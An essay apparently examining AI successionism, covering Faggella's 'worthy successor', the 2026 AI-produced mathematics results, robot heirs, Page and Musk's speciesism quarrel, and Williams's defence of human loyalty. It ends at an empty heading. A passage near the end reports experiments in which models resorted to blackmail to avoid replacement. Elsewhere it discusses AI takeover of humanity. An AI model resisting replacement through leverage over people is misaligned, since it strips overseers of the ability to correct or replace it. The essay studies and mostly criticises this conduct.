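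Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, wants an AGI that can "play the longest games". The phrase suggests a mind whose aims reach further into the future than ours, which is close to what Hurka called extent. Long-term aims can be good or terrible, so we would want to know what the mind was aiming for. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson prefers to talk about what humans should do. In his episode, he and Faggella discuss humanity as a steward of evolution, guiding how life changes without freezing it in its present form. This idea gives humans a continuing role and doesn't require them to give way to a successor.

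Of these guests, only Pearce judges a successor by welfare alone, and Sutton comes closest to judging it by ability alone. The disagreement is good evidence that "worthy" doesn't yet have an agreed meaning, even among people willing to discuss it with Faggella.

### "Says who?"

The writer David Shapiro once believed that AI would succeed humanity but now argues against that view. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) grants that machines will eventually surpass humans at practically everything that matters, because no law of physics makes the human body the best possible design. But he gives three reasons to doubt that they will replace us.

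Shapiro's first reason is that people want to go on existing, so nobody will invest in a machine meant to replace them. He concedes that investors could fund machines meant to serve us and get something else, but says he isn't convinced. He also expects many people to use superintelligence to perfect the human form rather than abandon it, since they could become as beautiful and healthy as "living gods" and still prefer to be human. That seems plausible for some people. Both points are forecasts, though, and Faggella could be right that a worthy successor would be a good thing even if nobody ever built one.

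Shapiro's third objection concerns value. He answers "says who?" to Faggella's claim that we should create a superior being and step aside. He asks by what standard humanity is inferior, and calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell". He is right that the second doesn't follow from the first. Faggella tries to supply the missing link by including people's glad consent in his definition of a worthy successor, but Shapiro doubts that even a sizeable minority would give it.

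Shapiro's charge that Faggella's outlook is rooted in misanthropy is less convincing. He says Faggella must think humanity inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, but the definition of a worthy successor only requires that something else be better. A father can hope his daughter will be wiser than he is without despising himself. Shapiro also says that potentia is, as far as he can tell, "the spark of life". That description fits the flame better than it fits potentia, which means a list of powers.

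Faggella's remark about how humans treat other species is more useful. He says that people, for all their faults, try to preserve many other forms of life, whereas machines might be apathetic towards them. This suggests testing a successor by how it treats beings that can do nothing for it. His two traits don't include this, though humans would probably care about it most after a handover.

Another criticism concerns how the succession would happen. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about human extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, for instance because people die early and in fear. On further-loss views, something else is lost as well, such as all the people who would have lived. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if we were gone. Faggella's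 flame is an answer to the further-loss view, because less is lost if a successor carries on what was valuable, but it doesn't address the equivalence view. If a machine kills eight billion people, an equivalence theorist will consider the killing equally bad whether the machine goes on to write great music or make paperclips.

### When to hand over

Faggella is more cautious about timing than his critics sometimes suggest. He told WIRED that, if anything, he was arguing for AI progress to slow down, to make sure it was going in the right direction. He thinks the present race is reckless and could produce an unworthy successor. In a conversation with London Futurists, he discussed a coming "Political Singularity", the point at which the public realises that the most important question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions.

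His criterion supports this caution. If a successor must be conscious, no one should hand anything over until there is a reliable way to detect consciousness in machines, and there is no sign that one will exist before very powerful AI does. The definition also gives no reason to hurry, because a successor that people would gladly prefer next year would presumably still be welcome in a century, when they would know much more about it.

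His symposium guests and many of his opponents could therefore support the same policy for a long time, although they want different outcomes. They would disagree if someone produced a machine that seemed to have both traits. *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), an interview with Faggella, includes a segment on succession scenarios that people should avoid. Shapiro describes one that is hard to guard against, in which people delegate a little more to machines and add a few more implants each year, until machines make the decisions that matter. Because there is no single moment of takeover, nobody in this scenario asks whether the successor is worthy.

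## AI mathematics in 2026 and achievement without a known subject

The paperclip maximiser and Faggella's successor are imaginary, but by the autumn of 2026 real machines were producing mathematics that would have made a human author famous. Nobody knows whether these machines experience anything, so they are a good test of what we would reward if we judged a successor by its knowledge or creativity.

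### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

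*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 a result. It reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems the model tried.

OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42 per cent of the results, or about 156, in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It warned that some of the others could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in new mathematics.

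Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person still has to confirm that it is the one mathematicians care about. If a conjecture concerns all even numbers and the typed version covers only those below 100, proving the typed version leaves the conjecture unproved. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made this comparison for the new results. A different mismatch had already turned up in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

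Human review has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the verified share at about 42 per cent. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

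Mathematicians have found it even harder to understand the proofs than to check them. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently find even good approximate answers to many problems (assuming, as most experts do, that they can't efficiently find exact ones). Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. The new proof has a Lean certificate, so it is very probably correct. After trying to read it, Moshkovitz told him, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics."

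In November a committee of five physicists accepted another OpenAI proof, which gives a rigorous basis to the Yang–Mills equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee checked that the Lean version matched the problem. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language.

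### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that it credited largely to its model, Claude. About 950 software agents running on Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, looking for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, they found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked 20 to examine closely. One agent noticed that, in some viruses that infect bacteria, a series of short DNA repeats sits beside the gene. CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar layout. Anthropic said its scientists only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does.

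Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had not yet published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had regularly used Claude and shared key findings with it. Mestre suggested that Anthropic might have trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing the system. As NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains, Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only the pattern beside it as new.

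Mestre may well have been first, but that doesn't show that Claude depended on his work, and NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic used it. If the agents recognised the pattern from the raw sequences alone, they did what his group had done, only later and faster. If they had absorbed his notes, much of the work was his. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because they can't inspect the training data and Anthropic's report didn't give the exact prompts.

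Mathematicians raised a related complaint about ten results that OpenAI published in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that its model found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing, and that people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

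### Bradford on difficulty and competence

Gwen Bradford set out the leading account of achievement in *Achievement* (2015). On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the process competently causes. A woman who climbs a mountain and a man who takes the cable car both reach the top, but only the climber has achieved something by getting there.

The process matters because many achievements, such as reaching a summit, have products that nobody needs. Bradford thinks the value lies largely in the capacities that the process exercises, because difficult work calls on the will and competent work calls on reason. When the product is valuable too, as with a vaccine, it would be just as valuable to patients if someone had found it by accident.

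A correct proof from a machine may be very useful whether or not the machine achieved anything. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has simplified his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof yet. People who judge a successor by its creativity, though, are usually praising the creator as well as the things it makes, so the process has to count.

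Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, and effort depends on who is making it. Tying a shoelace is hard for a four-year-old and easy for her father. The Unique Games Conjecture was hard for Moshkovitz, but the average result took OpenAI's model about three hours of computing. A harder problem takes a model more steps, but nobody knows whether any of those steps is an effort for it, as concentrating is for a tired student.

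If difficulty is relative to the one doing the work, greater ability makes achievement rarer, and a mind that found everything easy would achieve nothing, however much it produced. This is a problem for anyone who wants a more able successor because it would achieve more. Defenders of that view could instead measure difficulty by what is hard for humans, but then a pocket calculator achieves something whenever it multiplies two ten-digit numbers.

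The better reply is that a more capable mind can take on harder problems. Mathematics won't run out of them, and OpenAI's model failed on about nine-tenths of the ones it tried. On this view, a superior successor would have to keep working near the limit of its powers, because doing only what humans find impressive would be too easy for it to count as much of an achievement.

Requiring competence rules out lucky successes like that of Hurka's golfer. Roughly, Bradford thinks a person competently causes a product when she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring it about.

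A Lean certificate can't show that this condition holds, because it concerns only the finished proof. A machine that printed random symbols and kept whatever Lean accepted would, given unlimited time, find a proof of every provable theorem without understanding any of them. But with 100 possible symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, and a machine testing a billion billion of them a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. OpenAI's model got its results in hours, so it must have been very good at choosing which steps to try.

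Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs, which usually have to cover infinitely many cases. Producing such proofs takes skill by any ordinary standard, though skill may fall short of understanding, as with a pigeon that is very good at finding its way home but presumably couldn't explain how.

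The unreadable papers aren't strong evidence against understanding either, since some excellent mathematicians write badly. A better test would be to ask the model which assumptions a proof could do without, or how to adapt it to a related problem. If it reliably answered such questions, there would be little reason to deny that it understood the proof, at least if understanding is an ability. Someone who thinks understanding also involves a feeling of seeing why the theorem is true wouldn't be convinced by correct answers alone.

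### When the credit goes to nobody

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that as machines do more of the difficult work, people contribute too little to deserve credit for the result and lose one of the things that make work meaningful. This achievement gap is the reverse of the responsibility gap philosophers already worried about, in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly take the blame.

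*As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result because of rumours that an AI had found a proof. Their rush suggests they wanted more than for the world to know the answer, since they could have waited for the AI.

People still deserve some credit when a machine succeeds. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to obtain a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College called it largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. Similarly, OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. A mathematician who works out what one of these proofs means and explains it to everyone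 else will also have done something difficult, and done it competently.

This human credit would soon fade once machines had replaced humanity, because their proofs would depend less and less on human work. If the machines were also incapable of achievement, the theorems they proved would eventually be nobody's achievement.

### Can there be knowledge without a knower?

Karl Popper argued in the 1960s that there is knowledge "without a knowing subject". He thought that tables of logarithms calculated and printed by a computer contain knowledge even if nobody ever reads them. He also imagined a disaster that destroyed all our machines and everything people had learned, but left the libraries and our ability to learn from them. He thought civilisation could recover in time, but that recovery would take thousands of years if the libraries were destroyed too.

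The libraries matter a great deal in this story, but only because readers survive. If the disaster also killed everyone who could ever learn to read, it would hardly matter whether the books burned. Popper shows that a book's content doesn't depend on anybody's present state of mind, but it doesn't follow that the content is worth anything if it will never enter a mind again.

Ross, who counted knowledge as a state of mind, would have said that the tables contain none. But his view leaves open what counts as a state of mind. Functionalists hold that a belief is any state that plays the right part in a system, by responding to evidence and guiding what the system does. If they are right, a machine that feels nothing could have beliefs, and so could know that a theorem is true. John Searle held instead that a state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. On his view, a machine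 that could never be conscious would know nothing.

A third possibility is that unfeeling machines can have knowledge and achievements and even benefit from them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI agents plausibly have wellbeing, because several leading theories count things such as satisfied desires as good for a being whether or not it feels them. Bradford herself argues in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity* that philosophers have no good reason to assume that only conscious beings can have welfare. Anyone who rejects an unfeeling successor on that assumption should be able to defend it.

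The simplest defence is to ask what people would accept for themselves. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) imagines an offer of many extra years of life, which you would spend like a sleepwalker, with no awareness of what you were doing. In that time you might gain encyclopaedic knowledge or finish an ambitious novel, but neither you nor anyone else would ever consciously read the novel. He thinks few people would want such years.

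Someone who believes in unfelt goods can answer that sleepwalkers seem pitiful because we compare them with people who are awake. A fairer comparison is between sleepwalking and being dead. But even then, most people would probably be indifferent between the two, or would want the years of sleepwalking only for what they might do for others. That is hard to explain if knowledge and achievement are great goods even without experience.

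Erler's other case leaves out the question of what is good for you. He imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human, each advancing its own field with no conscious observer. He doubts that such a world has much value. An impersonal perfectionist could still grant it the negligible value that Moore once gave his beautiful world.

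### Robots as heirs

Erler was replying to Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who had proposed a use for artificial successors that doesn't involve displacing humans. In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), they supposed that the Earth had become completely uninhabitable for beings like us. People could prepare for this by building silicon successors that think and behave in human-like ways. Engineers would give an AI as much knowledge as possible, along with the behavioural dispositions that people consider their best, rather than copy anybody's mind into a computer. Erler calls the plan an insurance policy.

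Walter Glannon asked whether beings that feel nothing could have any value of their own. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, accept that intrinsic value may depend on sentience, but answer that unfeeling successors could still be valuable as a means. Such successors would be "active witnesses" to the good things humans had done, and they might bring back conscious beings, either by developing machines that could feel or by repeating and speeding up the natural processes that produced conscious life on Earth.

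The second of these uses is much more convincing than the first. A camera left running in an empty museum records the paintings but doesn't appreciate them, and a more sophisticated camera would do no better unless it could feel. Restarting conscious life would be valuable, but then the robots' knowledge of physics and poetry matters only because it might lead to someone who can enjoy it. If they proved theorems forever and never created a conscious being, the plan would have failed.

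Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that a superintelligence that wiped out humanity might itself be a reasonably satisfactory successor. Erler thinks this unlikely. The usual scenarios resemble the paperclip story, for example one in which a tool gives everyone cancer in order to find a cure quickly. There is no reason to expect such a machine to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in our successors. It would also be a poor insurance policy if it could decide whether the intended successors were ever built.

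Erler's broader worry is that the plan accepts extinction too quickly and that the effort would be better spent preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can do both, as a family can buy fire insurance and still keep matches away from the children. They don't want anyone to hasten extinction for the sake of the successors. They also object to calling an AI "rogue", because the word suggests a conscious agent acting dishonestly, when the machine may only have stopped serving human interests.

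They accept most of what Erler asked for on consciousness. They say that a zombie AI, which blindly carries out its orders, would not preserve the value that human beings have. Their robots should aim to create new forms of life that can become conscious. They also suggest building the successors partly from living tissue, such as brain organoids, which are tiny brain models grown from human cells. Glannon's question therefore changes the proposal so that an heir's worth depends on whether it leads to conscious life.

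### Acting without knowing

As with Faggella's successor, people may have to choose without knowing whether the machines are conscious. Even a small chance of consciousness could seem to favour the machines if there are enough of them. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the possibility that AI systems, singly or in total, might matter so much that their interests outweigh ours. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being conscious and a company can run 100 billion copies of it. The expected number of conscious copies is then 10 billion, more than the number of humans alive.

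The average is misleading, however, because the copies all share the same design, so either all 100 billion are conscious or, probably, none are. Replacing humanity with them would carry a 90% chance of leaving a universe with nobody conscious in it.

While humans are still here, they can avoid treating the machines cruelly, in case the machines feel something, and keep control of the future, in case they don't. These precautions could conflict if the machines had a strong interest in controlling the future, but an interest in being treated decently doesn't amount to that.

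The same doubt matters much less on the dying Earth that Lavazza and Vilaça imagine. If the robots feel nothing, the universe is no emptier than it would have been without them, so even a small chance of conscious descendants could justify building them. The main worry then is that the robots might be conscious and miserable, with no humans left to help them.

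## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the charge of speciesism

If machines turn out to be conscious and better than us at everything we admire, still putting humans first may look like mere prejudice. Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of this prejudice, known as speciesism, at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2015.

### What Page and Musk said

Max Tegmark, who witnessed the quarrel, described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page argued that things would almost certainly go well if people didn't try to stop or enslave digital minds, and called Musk a "specieist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk gave his own account in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified that he had asked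 Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

In both versions Page calls Musk a speciesist, but in Tegmark's he expects a good outcome and in Musk's he accepts human extinction. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk also testified that Page had predicted a utopia, which is closer to Tegmark's version. Musk had a motive to make Page sound alarming. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist, so the worse Page's opinions sounded, the better Musk's reason for founding it would seem. He also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google.

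The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it didn't have to decide what Page said at a party. Page doesn't seem to have given his own account in public. He probably did accuse Musk of speciesism, but it is much less certain that he would have accepted human extinction.

Musk's words are easier to establish because he posted them online. *The Silicon Man* (2026), an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, quotes the early ones. In August 2014 Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In April 2025 he wrote that they increasingly appeared to be just that. On 5 October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for such a bootloader, describing as a success what he had once hoped to avoid.

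Davis points out that a computer's bootloader stops running after startup but isn't necessarily deleted, so the image fits a humanity that survives with nothing important to do as well as an extinct one. In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that humans probably wouldn't stay in charge of machines that outclassed them as much as humans outclass chimpanzees. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. He concluded that it was better to keep building the technology and hope, since nobody could realistically stop it.

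A person can say all that and still want humans to survive. But in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi concluded in February that Musk no longer seemed so concerned about human survival, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. If that's right, Musk had adopted roughly the view he attributed to Page. Two months later, he told a jury that he had called that view insane.

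### Is it speciesist to oppose extinction?

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a dog and a human feel the same amount of pain, the dog's pain doesn't matter less because it belongs to a dog.

Under this principle, it is wrong for us to ignore the suffering of a machine that can suffer, but it is also wrong for the machine to ignore ours. Singer didn't think that a cleverer creature's pain counts for more than the same pain in a duller one. A person can object to an AI killing every human without thinking humans are special, since she can object just as strongly to an AI killing every elephant. If Page did say what Musk remembers, he was wrong by the standard he was appealing to.

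Preferring humans needs a defence only in a gentler case. Suppose conscious machines already live among us, are kinder and far more accomplished than we are, and could do more with the Earth. They ask us to stop having children. Everyone now alive would have a long and comfortable life, and the machines would find ways to make up for losing the joys of parenthood. Someone who still refuses seems to be putting humans first simply because they are human.

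### Bernard Williams on taking our own side

Bernard Williams, who had mocked the idea that the best human life consists in doing whatever only humans do, defended this sort of preference in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He agreed that human beings aren't important to the universe, but he thought nothing else is either, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. Things matter to particular beings, and human beings matter to us. If you hear that a person is trapped in a burning building, the fact that she's a person is reason enough to call for help, however intelligent she is.

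Williams tested the idea with a story about benevolent, fair aliens who come to govern the Earth. They understand us very well, and they conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that the world would be better without us. A person who judged everything impartially might feel bound to help them, but he thought the rest of us could properly ask that person whose side they were on.

If Williams is right, we may defend ourselves without first proving that we are the best beings available. The machines would be better by somebody's standards, and only people who cared enough about that excellence would have a reason to give way. Some might, such as a woman who has devoted her life to mathematics and sincerely wants better mathematicians to have the planet. Williams's argument shows only that she can't appeal to a cosmic standard against her neighbours, not that she is mistaken.

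Moore would have rejected the starting point, since in 1903 he thought his beautiful world was better than the filth whether or not anyone cared. If he was right, a more excellent civilisation might be better regardless of anyone's point of view. But people are often allowed to favour their own even when an impartial observer would choose differently. A father needn't give his daughter's university savings to a more gifted stranger. So there is a defence of humanity's refusal to give way that doesn't depend on whether Moore was right.

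Loyalty has limits, though. If humans kept a billion machines that could feel in misery because their labour was cheap, "we are human" would be a terrible reason to carry on, and we would admire the people who sided with the machines, just as we admire people who betray a government that commits atrocities. Williams's reason is strong when we are defending our lives and homes, but much weaker when we are justifying what we do to others.

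Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, questions the comparison itself. In a 2024 essay in *Noema*, she objected to calling AI systems "superhuman" just because they do certain tasks faster or better than people. Those who use the word this way assume that being human consists in performing tasks. In *The AI Mirror*, published the same year, she ties our values to the lives of creatures who are vulnerable and depend on one another. On this view, calling a machine a better human is a little like calling a car a better horse. The car is faster, but its speed is no reason to think it does well the things that make a horse's life good.

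Vallor's argument works best against judging a successor by its output. It is weaker in the case of the gentle machines who want us to stop having children, because they might also be vulnerable and dependent on one another. If they are, we would need Williams's argument.

### Could a racist say the same?

A successionist can reply that this loyalty sounds like that of a racist who admits that white people are no better than anyone else, but says that they matter more *to him* and that he needs no further reason. *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (Diamond, 2018) notes that Williams rejected the analogy. Roughly, he thought that "she is a human being" needs no further support as a reason, whereas racists, when pressed, usually make false claims about intelligence or character because even they sense that skin colour alone is no reason.

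Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how much speciesism has in common with racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. His objection has some force, because a candid racist who makes no false claims is still wrong, so the difference between speciesism and racism can't lie only in the excuses that racists give.

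A better test is what each preference denies to other people. An employer who turns away black applicants denies them something to which they have as good a claim as anyone. A mother who wouldn't exchange her son for a cleverer boy isn't denying the other boy anything, because children don't win a place in her family by being the ablest. Humanity's place on Earth is more like the son's place than like the job, at least while the machines are still only designs. Once conscious machines exist, they will need things too, and refusing them any share would start to look like the employer's conduct, though giving them a share doesn't mean giving them everything.

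The comparison with racism also counts against successionists. Racists have usually justified themselves by claiming superior ability. European colonists said that they would make better use of the land than the people living on it. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials had judged them "feeble-minded". The colonists and officials held false beliefs about who was able, but they also assumed that more able people may take what less able people have. The argument that a more capable successor may replace humanity relies on the same assumption, even if the successor really is more capable.

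A successionist could answer that she ranks only civilisations and that all persons have equal standing, as Buchanan thinks. But the colonists ranked civilisations too. A better answer is that a superior civilisation may replace an inferior one only if the inferior one agrees. The successor's right to take our place would then come from our consent, and its ability would at most give us a reason to consent.

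The worry about ranking people has some basis. One reader of the forum essay *It’s OK to be biased towards humans* had "no compunctions" about tying much of a person's moral worth, perhaps all of it, to intelligence. Another reader asked whether a genius who kills someone of average intelligence should then get away with it. The first comment is only one person's view, but it follows quite consistently from a premise that many admirers of intelligence share.

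The essay began with a quarrel about AI art, in which one side claims that machines learn as humans do and so deserve the same treatment, and the other denies that they learn at all. Both sides assume that a machine with a human-like ability deserves human treatment. The essay recommends dropping that assumption, so that people can admit that a machine is brilliant without owing it anything. This recommendation has held up, since a defence of humanity that depended on machines being bad at mathematics would have failed in 2026.

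But the essay's writer looks beyond the human species, and would welcome peaceful, artistic aliens. The writer also cares about certain "people-y qualities" that some animals share and a machine could have, but admits that these are hard to define, and leaves it to future humans to decide whether they trust an AI enough to hand it their future.

Impartial concern for machines also has a practical difficulty, which came up in the same discussion. A campaigner could build a trillion minds designed to suffer terribly unless Parliament passes his bill. If we count everyone's interests equally, Parliament would have to pass it. One reader proposed counting only the suffering of creatures that evolved, or of faithful copies of them. That would stop the campaigner, but it would also permit cruelty to a designed mind that really was in pain. It seems better to forbid people to build such minds, and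 to treat any that exist as victims of whoever built them.

### Finishing what we started

People who feel no special loyalty to humans may still have reasons to want humanity to survive. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, for example, thought that humanity would leave important business unfinished if it died out soon. Jonathan Knutzen develops this idea in "Unfinished Business", where he argues that our extinction would be a misfortune partly because of what humanity would fail to accomplish, apart from the happiness that future people would miss.

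This makes achievement a reason for humans to continue, although successionists usually cite it as a reason for them to stop. A novelist who has written half a book has a reason to finish it even if a better novelist lives next door, because the neighbour's book wouldn't complete hers.

A machine could take over some of humanity's projects. If we only want somebody to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, it doesn't matter who proves it, though nobody else can understand the proof for us. Other projects make no sense without us. Suppose two families have feuded for a century and are slowly making peace. If they all die and contented robots move into their houses, the street will be quiet, but the families won't have made peace. Humanity's attempts to end war and poverty are similar, because a successor that never had our wars can't end them for us.

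Millions of people have worked against malaria and slavery, and many people now alive have taken up their work. Those people have a reason to finish it, even if their neighbours don't. Sutton's talk of a human role might suggest that people owe the universe a part in its plans. Nobody does, so perhaps nobody owes humanity a part in projects that began before they were born. But the two cases differ, because people did take on these projects and the universe never adopted any plans.

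It is less clear how much weight this reason has. It would hardly justify letting a billion conscious machines suffer so that we could finish physics ourselves. It might also no longer apply if we ever completed everything we cared about. If our descendants gradually became posthuman, they might be continuing our projects rather than taking them over, so the reason counts more against replacement by strangers than against slow change.

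### An argument for Galaxy-brain Gavin

Mundane Mandy and Galaxy-brain Gavin are characters from online discussions of succession. Mandy wants her friends and family to live good lives in their own bodies. Gavin wants intelligence to flourish for as long as possible, whatever form it takes, and considers Mandy's attitude speciesist. According to a 2026 argument, Gavin should want humans to stay in charge even by his own standards.

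The argument relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Humanity is the result of billions of years of trial and error. An AI that destroyed us would probably have been improving itself for only a short time, so it would be more likely than humanity to stagnate or die out.

Under this rule, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years, if we have no reason to think we are seeing it at a special point in its existence. The table uses t = 100,000.

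| What we are counting | Years so far | Chance of another 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe crabs | 445 million | 99.98% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 75% |
| Humans with nuclear weapons | 81 | 0.08% |
| An AI that has maintained itself for a decade | 10 | 0.01% |

Humans do far better than the AI on these figures if we count from the origin of our species, but only eight times better if we count from 1945, when we acquired the means to wipe ourselves out. Crabs do best of all, but Gavin wants intelligence to flourish as well as survive, and we can't use the rule to predict who will achieve that.

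The argument also rests on a story about "Ants 2.0", which are as clever as pigeons but have lost the instincts to dig nests, lay scent trails and look after their young. If they replaced ordinary ants, they would soon die out, leaving neither kind. A superintelligence might similarly lack some unnoticed trait that evolution gave us. One candidate is the right amount of stability between generations. A mind that is too cautious about changing itself gets stuck, while one that is too eager loses its good qualities.

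The ants die because a pigeon isn't clever enough to work out what a nest is for. People can work this out, and hobbyists keep ant colonies alive for years without an ant's instincts. So the story shows that a little extra intelligence can't replace instinct, but leaves open whether a great deal could.

One reader asked why Gavin couldn't let the AIs take over and keep some humans around to help them out of ruts. The reply was that if the AIs' values caused the rut, they wouldn't want help, so the humans would have to be in control. There is a little evidence that AIs would resist such help. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, even by a model with the same goals. Those scenarios were artificial, but Gavin has reason to be nervous about giving permanent power to a mind that objects to being improved.

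Gavin's best reason, which doesn't depend on the Lindy effect, is that destroying humanity is much easier than building a civilisation that flourishes for a million years. An AI might do the first and fail at the second, and nobody could undo the mistake. He could wait and see whether machines can run a lasting society of their own, perhaps on another planet, while ours carries on. If they succeeded for a thousand years, this argument would be much weaker, and Mandy would have to rely on her own reasons.

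### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* why people might accept Page's charge without examining it. Most grew up admiring the heroes of the civil rights movement and distrusting anyone who ranks people by birth. "Don't be speciesist" gains force from that lesson, so defending humanity comes to feel like bigotry.

Kulveit thinks the idea appeals most to people who build AI. They know the arguments that AI could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will make their talents obsolete, and would rather be on the winning side of history. If replacing humanity is a noble step in evolution, all of these tensions disappear. He adds that chatbots can spread such ideas too, since people who believe a chatbot is conscious are more likely to protect it and keep using it.

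Kulveit says he is explaining why the ideas spread, whether or not they are true, though he believes they are false. One reader objected that he was explaining his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI risk. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about that group.

An unflattering origin does matter if a belief rests only on a feeling. A programmer who welcomes succession only because it feels uplifting should trust the feeling less once he learns that it would comfort him whether or not succession is good. But Kulveit's explanation can't be used against Page alone, because the same test applies to Mandy. Evolution favoured creatures that looked after their own kind, so we would probably feel attached to humanity whether or not it deserved to continue.

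His appendix does address the substance. He warns that successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the successions likely to happen soon would be good. He also points out that humans, individually and together, could become much wiser. If a wiser humanity decided to hand over to a successor, that would be very different from being pushed aside by competition.

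### Handover without replacement

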